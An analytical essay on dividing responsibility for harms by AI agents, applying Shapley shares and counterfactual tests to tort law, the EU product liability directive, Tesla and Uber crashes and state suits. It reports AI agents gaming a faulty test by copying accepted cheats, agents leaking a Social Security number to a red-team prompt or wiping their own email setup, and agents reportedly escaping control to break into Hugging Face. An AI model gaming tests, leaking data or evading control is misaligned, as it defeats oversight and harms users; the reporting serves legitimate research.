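Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models are not moral agents. Their outputs come from probabilities learned from data, and Keshet does not count randomly picking an output as a choice. Keshet also argues that responsibility requires commitments that an agent recognises as its own, and thinks these models lack them. This supports treating the AI agent's behaviour as fixed, like a fault in a machine.

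List (2024), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets a lower bar. A system has free will if it acts on goals, has alternatives to choose from, and controls its actions through states such as beliefs and desires. List would test for these conditions by asking whether viewing the system this way explains its behaviour well. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* reports that the philosopher Frank Martela examined two agents built on language models and found that generative AI meets all three conditions. But List describes free will as often considered a *precondition* for moral responsibility, so an agent could pass this test and still not be to blame.

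A more useful test for an investigator is whether the agent responds to reasons and instructions. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents email accounts and control of their own virtual machines, then invited twenty researchers to try to break them over two weeks. One agent refused to send an email with a forged sender address, even when the researcher called it a harmless exercise. Another refused a direct request for a Social Security number in an email, but disclosed the number when asked to forward the whole email. An agent that understood why the number was private would have refused both requests.

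These agents were too responsive to be described well as having "fixed behaviour", but their judgement wasn't reliable enough for an owner to depend on. Even if the agent doesn't make choices of its own, its conduct may still reflect someone else's choice.

### The developer's choice or the deployer's

The case for assigning the deletion to D depends on whether D could have trained the behaviour away. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) provides some evidence from 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. Their instructions forbade cheating, and they could instead submit honest code that failed the test or report the fault. In many of the experiments, they could also open a shared file of teammates' earlier submissions, usually labelled "accepted"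 or "rejected".

Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In a more controlled experiment, Vaid varied the number of accepted cheats in the file, and going from none to one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96%. These agents ran on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

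So at least one developer has built a model that doesn't copy cheats in this setting, which makes it harder for others to call the behaviour unavoidable. However, Vaid also cites a study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Training may therefore make such behaviour much less likely without ruling it out in every setting. In that case D could not have guaranteed that the agent would refrain, so {D} is not a preventing coalition. A test based on an acceptable level of risk would fit D's position better.

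The same experiments give reasons to look at whoever sets up the agent's surroundings. In one experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be labelled accepted, compared with 4 of 68 in a group that wasn't told this. If P wrote an instruction with a similar effect, such as telling the agent that only free storage space counted, P had a large part in the deletion, even though D trained the model.

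It may also be unclear who the developer is. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the agent (the software that coordinates a task) from the language model and tools it uses. It treats the agent as a proxy for the intent of its author or designer. In the PocketOS case, Cursor was the agent and Anthropic supplied the model. If P had built the agent itself using a model it had bought, P would be the author as well as the deployer.

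Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers. There are two ways to do this. If D takes over the agent's *power* to refrain, the shares are those in the table, 2/3 for D and 1/6 each for P and H. If a regulator instead works out the agent's *share* and adds it to D's, D still has 2/3, but P has 1/4 and H only 1/12. H would pay $10,000 under the first method and $5,000 under the second.

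Transferring the power makes sense if D controlled the agent's conduct, but transferring the share is better if D is only financially responsible for the agent, as an insurer might be.

### A party that cannot pay

Counting the agent as a party formally removes the responsibility void, because the agent could have saved the records on its own and is therefore counterfactually responsible. But the agent owes $35,000 of the $60,000 fine and has no money. Adding it as a party also reduces P's share from $40,000 to $15,000.

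Companies would have reason to favour this model, but some laws already bar the defence that an AI acted on its own. A regulator could recover the missing money by charging the other three in proportion to their shares. P would then pay $36,000, and D and H would each pay $12,000.

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that the law should sometimes hold AI agents themselves liable, whether or not they are conscious. They compare an AI agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. Wal-Mart may have had no way to foresee or stop the murder, but the employee could have prevented it by not committing it, so a legal system that could punish only Wal-Mart would deter very little. Likewise, the people behind an AI agent can't check every decision it makes. If the agent pursues goals, a penalty that gets in the way of those goals should change its behaviour.

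Counting an AI agent as one of the parties works only if the agent has something to lose. Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "A-corp", which AI agents would run and identifiable humans would own. It could hold money and computing power, make contracts, and be sued. The agents running it would need those resources for their own goals, so they would have a reason to avoid having to pay damages. Its human owners could also be liable if they could reasonably have prevented the harm.

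An A-corp with $35,000 could pay the agent's part of the fine, but P might prefer to set up one with $500, which could not. The fine also deters the agent only if the agent will still exist when the penalty comes, or at least has goals that the penalty would frustrate. An agent that runs for a few minutes and then shuts down may meet neither condition. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the harder case of an AI that causes harm but has no identifiable owner. No P could then take over the agent's share, although D and H might still have a case to answer.

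### A gap or an abundance

According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), Matthias's argument about loss of control means that society must choose between banning learning machines and accepting the responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow's work on "killer robots" is part of the same debate.

This argument is much stronger for the agent's conduct than for the safeguards. Even if nobody could have predicted or controlled the deletion, people still controlled the safeguards. P decided whether to assign an overseer, and D and H made their own decisions about the prompt and the backup.

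Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that harms from AI leave too many responsible people, not too few. Kiener is concerned with *answerability*, a duty to explain oneself to those harmed. Someone is answerable for a harm, even if they are not at fault, when they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Kiener's model is Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver isn't to blame, but it would be callous of him to tell the parents that the accident had nothing to do with him. He owes them an explanation, and perhaps an apology.

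A self-driving lorry has no driver, but engineers, testers, regulators, users and executives all contribute to how it behaves and have duties to guard against accidents. Kiener concludes that many of them will be answerable when it hits someone. But it isn't feasible to hold everyone answerable, and picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

Shapira and colleagues describe a real case of this kind. A researcher who didn't own the agent asked it to keep a secret, then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. The agent had no tool for deleting single emails, so it offered to reset the whole account. The researcher agreed, and the agent wiped its own email setup, which its owner then had to reinstall. The secret was still in the online mailbox. Shapira and colleagues list five parties that might be at fault: the researcher who made the request, the agent, the owner who set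 no access controls, the framework developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to its machine, and the company that trained the model.

If we assume that the reset needed something from all five parties, each could have prevented it alone, and each gets a Shapley share of 1/5. If we treat the agent's behaviour as fixed, or attribute its conduct to the owner or the model's provider, the other four get 1/4 each. So how we count the agent matters far less here than in the records example, where P, D and H need one another to prevent the loss.

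Kiener would object to dividing responsibility at all. Following the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, Kiener rejects the idea that responsibility is like a pie, with smaller slices when more people are involved. This is a good reason to be suspicious of a calculation in which P's share falls from 2/3 to 1/4 when the agent is added to the list, because P behaved no better and still owes its customers the same explanation. The objection has less force against dividing a fine.

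Critics could also reply that answerability isn't enough, because there may still be nobody to blame. Kiener responds that if people reliably answered for the harms they contributed to, it isn't clear why we would also need blame, unless their answers revealed a fault. That seems right for pure accidents. In the main case of the records example, though, an inquiry would find that three companies had each left out a precaution, and the companies would dispute whether those omissions were faults.

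### Many copies of one model

An AI agent can split a job among copies of itself. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that an agent can create copies and sub-agents without registering them anywhere, so the person legally responsible may not know they exist. Arbel and colleagues imagine an agent that creates seventeen copies of itself to improve someone's home internet connection, and ask whether these are one agent or seventeen.

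For Shapley shares, the answer matters enormously. Suppose the agent in the records example hands its work to seventeen copies. The rounded shares are:

| How the copies count | All copies together | P | D | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one party | 58% | 25% | 8% | 8% |
| 17 parties, any of which could delete the records alone | 6% | 61% | 16% | 16% |
| 17 parties, which all had to approve the deletion | 99% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

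If any copy can delete the records alone, the copies prevent the loss only if all seventeen refrain. P and either D or H will usually have joined before the last copy does, so the copies get little credit. If the deletion needs every copy's approval, any one copy can stop it, and a copy nearly always joins before P has a partner. P could therefore reduce its share from 61% to less than 1% by adding a voting rule, even if all the copies always vote the same way.

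Arbel and colleagues would count agents by their goals. They explain why with the example of twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever Betty does something wrong. If Betty cares only about herself, punishing Anna won't deter her, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so the law has to treat them as one.

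This is a sensible rule for deciding whom to penalise. To decide who could have prevented a harm, we also need to know whether one copy could have acted differently while the others acted as they did. Sharing a model doesn't settle that. Doug and Mira, two agents that Shapira and colleagues studied, both ran on Claude Opus 4.6. When a researcher separately asked each to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. After the two discussed the requests, Mira adopted Doug's more cautious policy.

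In another test, a researcher emailed both agents, pretending to be their owner and claiming that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. Both agents rejected the claim, and one called their agreement "good redundancy". But both had relied on the owner's Discord account, one of the accounts supposedly taken over, so both checks would have failed if the story had been true.

Vaid measured this kind of dependence on a larger scale, in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours, with no label showing whether it had been accepted. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. The share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. None of the 3,055 agents working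 on a second problem cheated, so the spread wasn't inevitable.

A model that assumes agents choose independently can greatly overstate the value of a second check. Suppose two agents must both approve any deletion. In the gpt-5.6-luna group, 7% of agents cheated when working alone. If each agent wrongly approved a deletion 7% of the time, independently of the other, both would do so about 0.5% of the time. If the second agent instead saw the first one's approval and copied it 94% of the time, both would wrongly approve about 6.6% of the time, which is only slightly less than the 7% rate with one agent.

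An agent's role can restore some of its independence. When Vaid made another gpt-5.6-luna agent a reviewer, it approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Even so, cheating spread to 59 of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats.

Dependence also makes it harder to say who could have prevented the harm. As with the three prison guards, an early action can influence later ones. If the first agent had been honest, many later ones might have been honest too, so the first agent's cheating may be a but-for cause of theirs. That influence could be very hard to trace in an incident with hundreds of agents, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

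It may be easier to look at whoever controls what the agents can see. In Vaid's networks, warnings from the honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, instead of 30%. A deployer that runs hundreds of copies of an agent decides whether they share a record, what the record's labels mean and whether warnings reach every copy. Those decisions belong in the model as the deployer's own actions, even if the agents count as separate parties.

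## Using the analysis to decide legal liability

Suppose one of P's business customers loses $60,000 because the records are gone, and sues P, D and H for negligence. The customer would have to show that each defendant had a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the law compensates this kind of loss. The formal tests mainly concern causation, though they can also help with breach. The fact that a defendant could have prevented a loss doesn't establish that it had a duty to do so.

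### Power without a duty

Under English and American common law, a stranger who walks past a drowning child usually has no duty to attempt a rescue, even if it would be easy. A regulator that could have banned the agent may also escape liability, because courts often hold that regulators have duties to the public in general but not to a particular victim. If an investigator added such a regulator to the records example, its Shapley share would be 7/12, the same as the agent's when the agent counted as a party, and P's share would again fall to 1/4. But a court might well dismiss the claim against the regulator before considering these shares.

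D and H may also drop out of the case early, because common-law courts are often reluctant to make a defendant pay for a purely financial loss suffered by someone with whom it had no contract. If only P had a contract with the customer, P could be the only defendant left, although it couldn't have saved the records on its own.

Breach depends on what a reasonable party would have done, so the cost of precautions matters. In a 1947 case about an unattended barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand proposed that a party is negligent if it fails to take a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have avoided.

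This formula is hard to apply to several parties, as the earlier figures for the records example show. The risk of loss was 40% without safeguards, 2% if P and D acted, and 6% if only P and H did. P's overseer cost $30,000, D's prompt $5,000 and H's backup $20,000. If each party expects the others to do nothing, its own precaution won't reduce the risk, so none of them is negligent. The responsibility void then appears at the breach stage, before the court considers causation.

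Courts can avoid this result by assuming that each party expects the others to take reasonable care. But on that assumption H is never negligent, because H's backup adds nothing if P and D both act. If H keeps a backup, D's prompt reduces the risk only from 6% to 2%, so it is worth its $5,000 cost only if the total loss to all of P's customers would exceed $125,000. P's overseer is worth its $30,000 cost once that loss would exceed about $79,000. So only P is negligent if the loss would be $100,000, and both P and D are if it would be $200,000.

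Under strict liability, the claimant doesn't have to prove a breach. A manufacturer may have to pay for the harm its defective product causes even if it took every reasonable precaution, and sometimes even if it couldn't have made the product safe. The usual justification is that the manufacturer profits from the product and can insure against the harm or spread the cost over all its customers. That justification has little to do with the counterfactual test, under which a party that couldn't have prevented the harm is never responsible.

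### Losses with no single but-for cause

Courts normally use the but-for test for causation, which would clear all three defendants in the main case of the records example. But the law has long had exceptions for such cases. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire alone would have destroyed it, American courts generally hold both liable.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, extends this rule to groups. In one example, three people carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, and it rolls over. Any two of them could have pushed it over, but one alone could not. The *Restatement* counts all three as causes. The same reasoning would make P, D and H all causes of the loss, as NESS does.

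Courts have been less consistent about omissions. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a hire company had failed to discover that a car's brakes were faulty, but there was evidence that the driver never tried to use them. The Alabama Supreme Court held that the faulty brakes did not cause the accident if the driver had not tried to brake. D could use this case in its defence by arguing that a missing prompt is like faulty brakes that the driver never tried to use.

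The table shows how a court might decide the customer's case on different facts. In every version, P assigned nobody, and all three parties made their choices at the same time.

| Facts | Who would probably be liable |
|---|---|
| Nobody took a precaution, and all three had a duty to | P, D and H under the rule for merging fires, or P alone under the reasoning about the brakes |
| The same, but H had no duty to keep a backup | P and D, or P alone |
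| D built the prompt, and all three had a duty to act | P |
| Nobody took a precaution, but nobody could have foreseen the deletion | nobody |
| The agent was a defective product under a strict liability rule | D, and P too if it was careless |

The minimal preventing coalitions are {P, D} and {P, H} in every row. A court's answer varies because it also considers promises, foresight and what each party did. The third row shows an advantage of the legal approach, which clears D for building the prompt without needing an extra condition.

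Sometimes the evidence doesn't show who caused the harm. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. He couldn't prove whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held both hunters liable unless one of them could show that the pellet wasn't his.

A power test also identifies the pair, but for a different reason. Neither hunter alone could have guaranteed the companion's safety, because the other might still have fired, but together they could have. If a witness later proved which gun had fired the pellet, a court would release the other hunter, even though that hunter would still belong to the minimal preventing coalition.

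In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the same court divided liability by formula. Women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy couldn't identify which company had made the pills, so the court let them recover damages from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Courts therefore don't object to numerical shares in principle. But a market share is an estimate of how much of the harm a company's pills caused, whereas a Shapley share measures the power to prevent it.

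### Who pays the claimant

Under *joint and several liability*, each liable defendant owes the claimant the full amount. The customer could collect all $60,000 from H, and H could then seek *contribution* from P and D, meaning repayment of their shares. Under *several liability*, each defendant owes only its own share.

Suppose a court used Shapley shares, so P's share was $40,000 and D's and H's were $10,000 each. If P is bankrupt, the customer still gets $60,000 under joint and several liability, and D and H end up paying $30,000 each. Under several liability, the customer gets only $20,000. The shares are the same under both rules, but the rule determines who bears the risk that P can't pay.

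A power-based share would therefore be most relevant when the defendants dispute contribution, after the victim has been paid. Even then, courts usually consider how badly each defendant behaved. If H forgot its backup and D deliberately left out the prompt to save $5,000, a judge could reasonably make D pay more than H, even though their Shapley shares are equal.

### Europe's new product liability rules

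The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Software counts as a product, except for free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. The developer of an AI system should count as a manufacturer under one of the directive's recitals, according to the legal news service DataGuidance.

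A manufacturer is liable for damage caused by its defective products, even if it wasn't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product, which other products they would use with it, and whether it can keep learning after its release.

The business customer in the records example couldn't sue under the directive, which gives rights only to natural persons and doesn't cover data used for professional purposes. If the agent had instead deleted family photographs that P stored for members of the public, and a defect in the agent had caused the loss, D would owe compensation for all of it. P's failure to assign an overseer wouldn't reduce that amount, because under the directive a third party's act or omission doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability.

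The directive would not cover P unless P had substantially modified the agent or presented it as its own product. It probably would not cover H either, unless D had integrated H's storage into the agent or approved its integration. National law would determine whether P or H owed anything for carelessness. D could therefore bear the whole cost even though its Shapley share is only 1/6.

*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* argues for nearly the opposite. Under its "Downstream Principle", whoever receives a service is responsible for deciding whether to rely on it, and can arrange a second provider in case the first fails. Someone who accepts a tool's terms and conditions becomes responsible for using it safely, and the provider remains responsible only for serious bugs. This fits P fairly well, because P chose the agent and could have bought a second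 backup. But the owner of the photographs is even further downstream and may not know that P uses an AI agent. The directive protects such people by barring manufacturers from limiting their liability to them by contract.

Whether D's product caused the loss could depend on how the claimant describes the defect. If the agent was defective because it deleted photographs without being asked, it clearly caused the loss. If it was defective because it had no confirmation prompt, D could argue that a prompt would have changed nothing, since P had nobody to answer it. The directive doesn't define causation, so courts would have to decide whether to accept that argument.

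It does help claimants with proof. A court must presume that a product was defective if the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence. It must presume a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect or causal link is likely. Defendants can rebut any of these presumptions, and D might use a model like the one in the records example to do so.

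D can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This resembles the formal tests that require a party to have known how to prevent the harm. However, the standard is what anyone could have discovered, so D can't use this defence merely because it failed to test its agent. Member states can make exceptions to the defence. If a manufacturer still controls its software after selling it and fails to provide a necessary safety update, it can't avoid liability by showing that the product was safe when sold. Liability under the directive can therefore depend on whether a developer could have prevented the harm after release.

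If several companies are liable under the directive, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them. The company that pays can then seek contributions from the others under national law, but the directive has no formula for dividing the cost. If nobody is liable, or the liable companies are insolvent, member states may compensate victims through special schemes, preferably not funded by public revenue. Such schemes are a sensible response to some responsibility voids, because victims may need money whether or not anyone is to blame.

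A second directive would have made it easier to sue over carelessness. The European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive in 2022, and it would have let courts sometimes presume that a defendant's fault caused what an AI system did or failed to do. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and it later did so. P's business customer would therefore have to rely on national law.

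### Blaming the AI in California

Since January 2026, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". The law firm Baker Botts describes the prohibition as narrow but targeted.

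The law makes it hard for P to argue that the agent should bear 7/12 of the responsibility and P only 1/4. P might call the agent an "entity", but a court would probably reject an argument that defeats the purpose of the law.

D could still argue that its prompt would have been useless without an overseer, because that argument is about P's conduct. P and H could make similar arguments about the others. The law therefore addresses the responsibility gap created when companies blame the machine, but not the one created when they blame one another.

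### *Benavides v. Tesla*

An American jury has divided responsibility between a driver and the maker of his car's driver-assistance system. In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a dropped phone. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed a 22-year-old woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee had been using Tesla's Autopilot, which can steer and control the car's speed but requires the driver to pay attention.

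Tesla argued before the trial that McGee was to blame. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the court largely rejected that argument and let the main design claims go to a jury. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, Marquette Law School later reported.

The law firm Hanson Bridgett reports full compensatory awards of $59 million to Benavides Leon's parents and $70 million to Angulo. Tesla had to pay 33% of each, about $19.5 million and $23.1 million. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability for negligence, so Tesla didn't have to pay McGee's share. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, which the 67–33 split did not reduce.

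In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) argued that no car in the world could have prevented the crash in 2019. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention. The plaintiffs had criticised Tesla for leaving out three safety features. The second column of the table uses Tesla's account of the market, and the third applies the formal test.

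| Feature that Tesla left out | Cars that had it in 2019 | Would it have guaranteed that the crash didn't happen? |
|---|---|---|
| Geofencing to prevent the use of Autopilot on unsuitable roads | one model | no, because McGee could have driven the same way without Autopilot |
| A camera to check that the driver is paying attention | four models | no, because McGee could have ignored its warnings |
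| Automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane | none | possibly, if it could override the accelerator |

Tesla argues that nothing could have prevented the crash because the first two features wouldn't have stopped McGee and no manufacturer offered the third. But the fact that no manufacturer offered a feature doesn't prove that Tesla couldn't have built it. The Model S had detected the parked car that McGee hit, using software that collected data but wasn't connected to the brakes.

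Tesla replied that automatic braking for objects outside the lane would have caused false alarms and other accidents. This objection is serious because a feature that would have prevented this crash could still have made driving more dangerous overall. A model of a single crash can't show whether it would have.

A power-based share can't produce the jury's 67–33 split in a model that has two parties and scores each coalition as 1 or 0. If McGee could have guaranteed by himself that there would be no crash, and Tesla could not, he gets 100%. If each could have guaranteed it, each gets 50%.

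Shapley shares can match the jury's split almost exactly if Tesla counts as two parties. Suppose that either McGee or two Tesla teams acting together could have prevented the crash. McGee's share is then 2/3, and each team's is 1/6. But there is no reason to think the jury was counting teams at Tesla, so the match is a coincidence. It shows how easily someone could adjust a model after a verdict to support it.

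The probabilistic method from the 2026 paper on self-driving cars is a more useful check. An attentive McGee would have avoided the crash. Suppose that, with McGee driving as he did, better safeguards would have reduced the probability of a crash from 100% to *r*. McGee's share is then (1 + *r*)/2, and Tesla's is (1 − *r*)/2. For Tesla's share to be 33%, *r* must be 34%, so the safeguards would have needed a 66% chance of preventing the crash. Tesla's share can't exceed 50%, however good the missing safeguards were.

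A lawyer could ask experts on both sides whether 66% is realistic. If they all said 5%, Tesla's share on this method would be only 2.5%, and the verdict would need another justification. One may be that Tesla influenced McGee's choice to look for the phone, which a model that takes his behaviour as given leaves out. Autoblog reports that the jury thought the way Tesla designed and introduced Autopilot had encouraged drivers to stop paying attention. Jurors can also consider how far each party's conduct fell below a reasonable standard, which the calculation doesn't include.

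In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom, who presided over the case, refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Electrek reports that she had also penalised Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations. Tesla had told the plaintiffs that certain crash data did not exist, but an outside researcher retrieved it. Without such data, it can be impossible to work out who could have acted and when.

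Tesla's appeal to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit is pending, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). In July, the Chamber and its allies asked the court to throw out the verdict and to reject any duty to adopt safety features that aren't standard in the industry. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting Tesla the same day. Part of the dispute is therefore whether a manufacturer that could add a safeguard has a legal duty to do so, which a test of who had the power to prevent the harm can't resolve.

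### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over its AI agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards during testing that it includes in its public models, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

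California says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state's complaint says the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, as reported in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

If these allegations are true, OpenAI would probably satisfy several of the formal conditions for responsibility. It could have kept the safeguards or stopped the tests, and the earlier escapes gave it reason to expect more. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit singles out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. That might help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but not that the problem was hard to foresee.

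The formal methods for dividing responsibility would have little use in this case. California is suing under its Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance (interference with rights that the public shares), rather than for negligence. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. None of this requires a court to divide one loss among several companies. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's June 2026 suit includes claims of negligence and strict liability. Disputes about causation and comparative fault could therefore matter more in that case.

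An investigator might add Hugging Face to a model of the incident, because better security there might also have stopped the agents. California's position is that businesses and the public shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments. This is a claim about who has the duty to prevent the harm, so it could be right even if Hugging Face had the power to stop the attack.

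### Formal causal models in court

*Causal Analysis for Attributing Responsibility in Legal Cases* (Chockler, Fenton, Keppens and Lagnado, 2015) applies a formal causal framework to a real case, the death of Peter Connelly, known as Baby P, in London in 2007. He had suffered months of abuse at home while social workers, doctors and police had contact with the family. The framework can be used to assess how far each of many parties caused a harm or could have prevented it.

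The criminal case shows another way to deal with the problem. The courts convicted three adults from the household of causing or allowing the child's death. Parliament created this offence in 2004, partly because prosecutors often couldn't prove which adult had killed a child. It covers members of a household who should have known of a serious risk and didn't take reasonable steps to protect the child. Liability depends on the power to act, knowledge and a duty, and the prosecution doesn't have to prove who struck the fatal blow.

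Later research has paid more attention to how lawyers argue about causes. In *Arguing about Causes in Law*, Liepiņa, Sartor and Wyner (2020) compared the but-for test, NESS and actual causation, and built a framework to represent causal arguments and objections to them. They applied it to an American dispute about whether a vaccine had injured a patient. Their approach may suit courts better than a single number, because each side can challenge a particular step in the argument.

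Courts don't seem to use these methods routinely, and judges have been wary of mathematics that jurors must work through themselves. In *R v Adams* (1996), a defence expert showed jurors how to combine the evidence using Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating probabilities. The English Court of Appeal criticised this for drawing them into unnecessary complexity. A Shapley calculation would probably meet the same objection, though a simple table showing which groups could have prevented which harms might avoid it.

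### Where lawyers could use the method

Lawyers could look for missing defendants by listing every safeguard that might have prevented the harm, identifying who controlled each one, and working out the minimal preventing coalitions. In the records example, this would lead them to H, which they might otherwise overlook because it neither built nor used the agent. California's complaint against OpenAI also names 100 unidentified defendants, a common practice that lets a claimant add parties later. The method can also help defendants, who in Florida can ask the jury to assign part of the fault to someone who isn't being sued, as happened with McGee.

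The method can also clarify a claim that nothing could have been done. If D says that it couldn't have saved the records, that is true of D acting alone, but D and P could have saved them together. The customer's lawyer could then ask whether D told P that its agent needed an overseer, and whether P would have listened. If D claims instead that nobody knew how to prevent the loss, the lawyer needs evidence about what each company knew. A model can separate these claims, but it can't show which is true.

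Contracts may be the best place to use the analysis, because the parties can agree on the model before anything goes wrong. P and D could see that an overseer and a prompt are the cheapest effective combination, at $35,000. Their contract could make each of them responsible for one precaution and require each to warn the other if its precaution stops working. It could make P's duty independent of D's, so that a missing prompt doesn't excuse a missing overseer. The parties could also agree that a company that did its part owes the others nothing. Under the EU directive, such terms can't reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person, but companies may have more freedom in dividing the cost among themselves afterwards. For example, a manufacturer can agree not to recover its costs from a small company that supplied a defective software component.

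A court shouldn't use the shares as a substitute for percentages of fault. It would first have to decide whether the AI agent is a party, whether a company counts as one party or several, and how to describe the harm. Each decision can change the shares even when the defendants' conduct stays the same. The shares are even less suitable for setting punitive damages, because those damages depend on how reprehensible a defendant's conduct was, and the shares don't reflect motive.

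## Using the analysis to review incidents

An incident review tries to prevent similar harms, rather than decide who should pay for one, as a court does. Reviewers therefore need to know which changes would prevent those harms and who could make them. Listing the minimal preventing coalitions helps because it can show that a sensible-looking recommendation would not work.

A reviewer's recommendations can rule out a repeat of the harm only if the parties that carry them out include a preventing coalition. In the records example, suppose the reviewer recommends that D build the prompt and H keep a backup, and both comply. If P again assigns nobody, the records will be lost again, because {D, H} is not a preventing coalition.

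Safety engineers have made similar checks since the 1960s with fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures can combine to cause an accident. A *minimal cut set* is a set of just enough failures to cause the accident, and a *minimal path set* is a set of just enough working components to prevent it. In the records example, the minimal cut sets are {P} and {D, H}, and the minimal path sets are {P, D} and {P, H}. The coalition version applies this kind of check to people and organisations, which, unlike components, can know things, refuse requests and respond to one another.

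### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary.

Naumov models the crash as a game between the operator and the autopilot. The operator can stop the car or leave it to the autopilot. The autopilot can then stop the car or return control to the operator, who has a last chance to stop. If neither stops the car, both are counterfactually responsible for the death. Only the operator is responsible for seeing to it that the death occurred, because the operator's last move made it unavoidable.

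Naumov bases this on the claim that Uber's car was designed to pass control to the human a few seconds before a collision, and cites the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigated the crash. But the summary in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes no such handover. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact and tracked her until the crash, but it never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber designed the car not to use emergency braking to soften a collision and relied on the operator to step in. The operator was looking down towards her phone until about a second before impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

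According to the newsletter article *Blind Spot*, the car alerted the operator that it was slowing down about 0.2 seconds before impact, enough time for it to travel about 12 feet. So her last chance in Naumov's model didn't really exist. Her real chance came earlier, while the car was still driving itself. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

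The estimate of the autopilot's power to stop also needs correcting. A rule of braking for every object it couldn't classify might have saved Herzberg, though the car would have stopped constantly, but only Uber's engineers could have chosen that rule.

To stop the human and the autopilot sharing responsibility, Naumov proposes a redesign in which the human, not the autopilot, decides when to change over. Uber's car already worked much like this, since the operator could take control at any time by braking or steering. If we apply the redesigned model to a crash while the autopilot is driving, the operator is counterfactually responsible, because she could have taken over and driven safely. The autopilot isn't, because it could not guarantee that she wouldn't take over and crash, although it still counts as having seen to the collision. The redesign makes responsibility clearer by moving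 it towards the person who had the least say in how the system worked.

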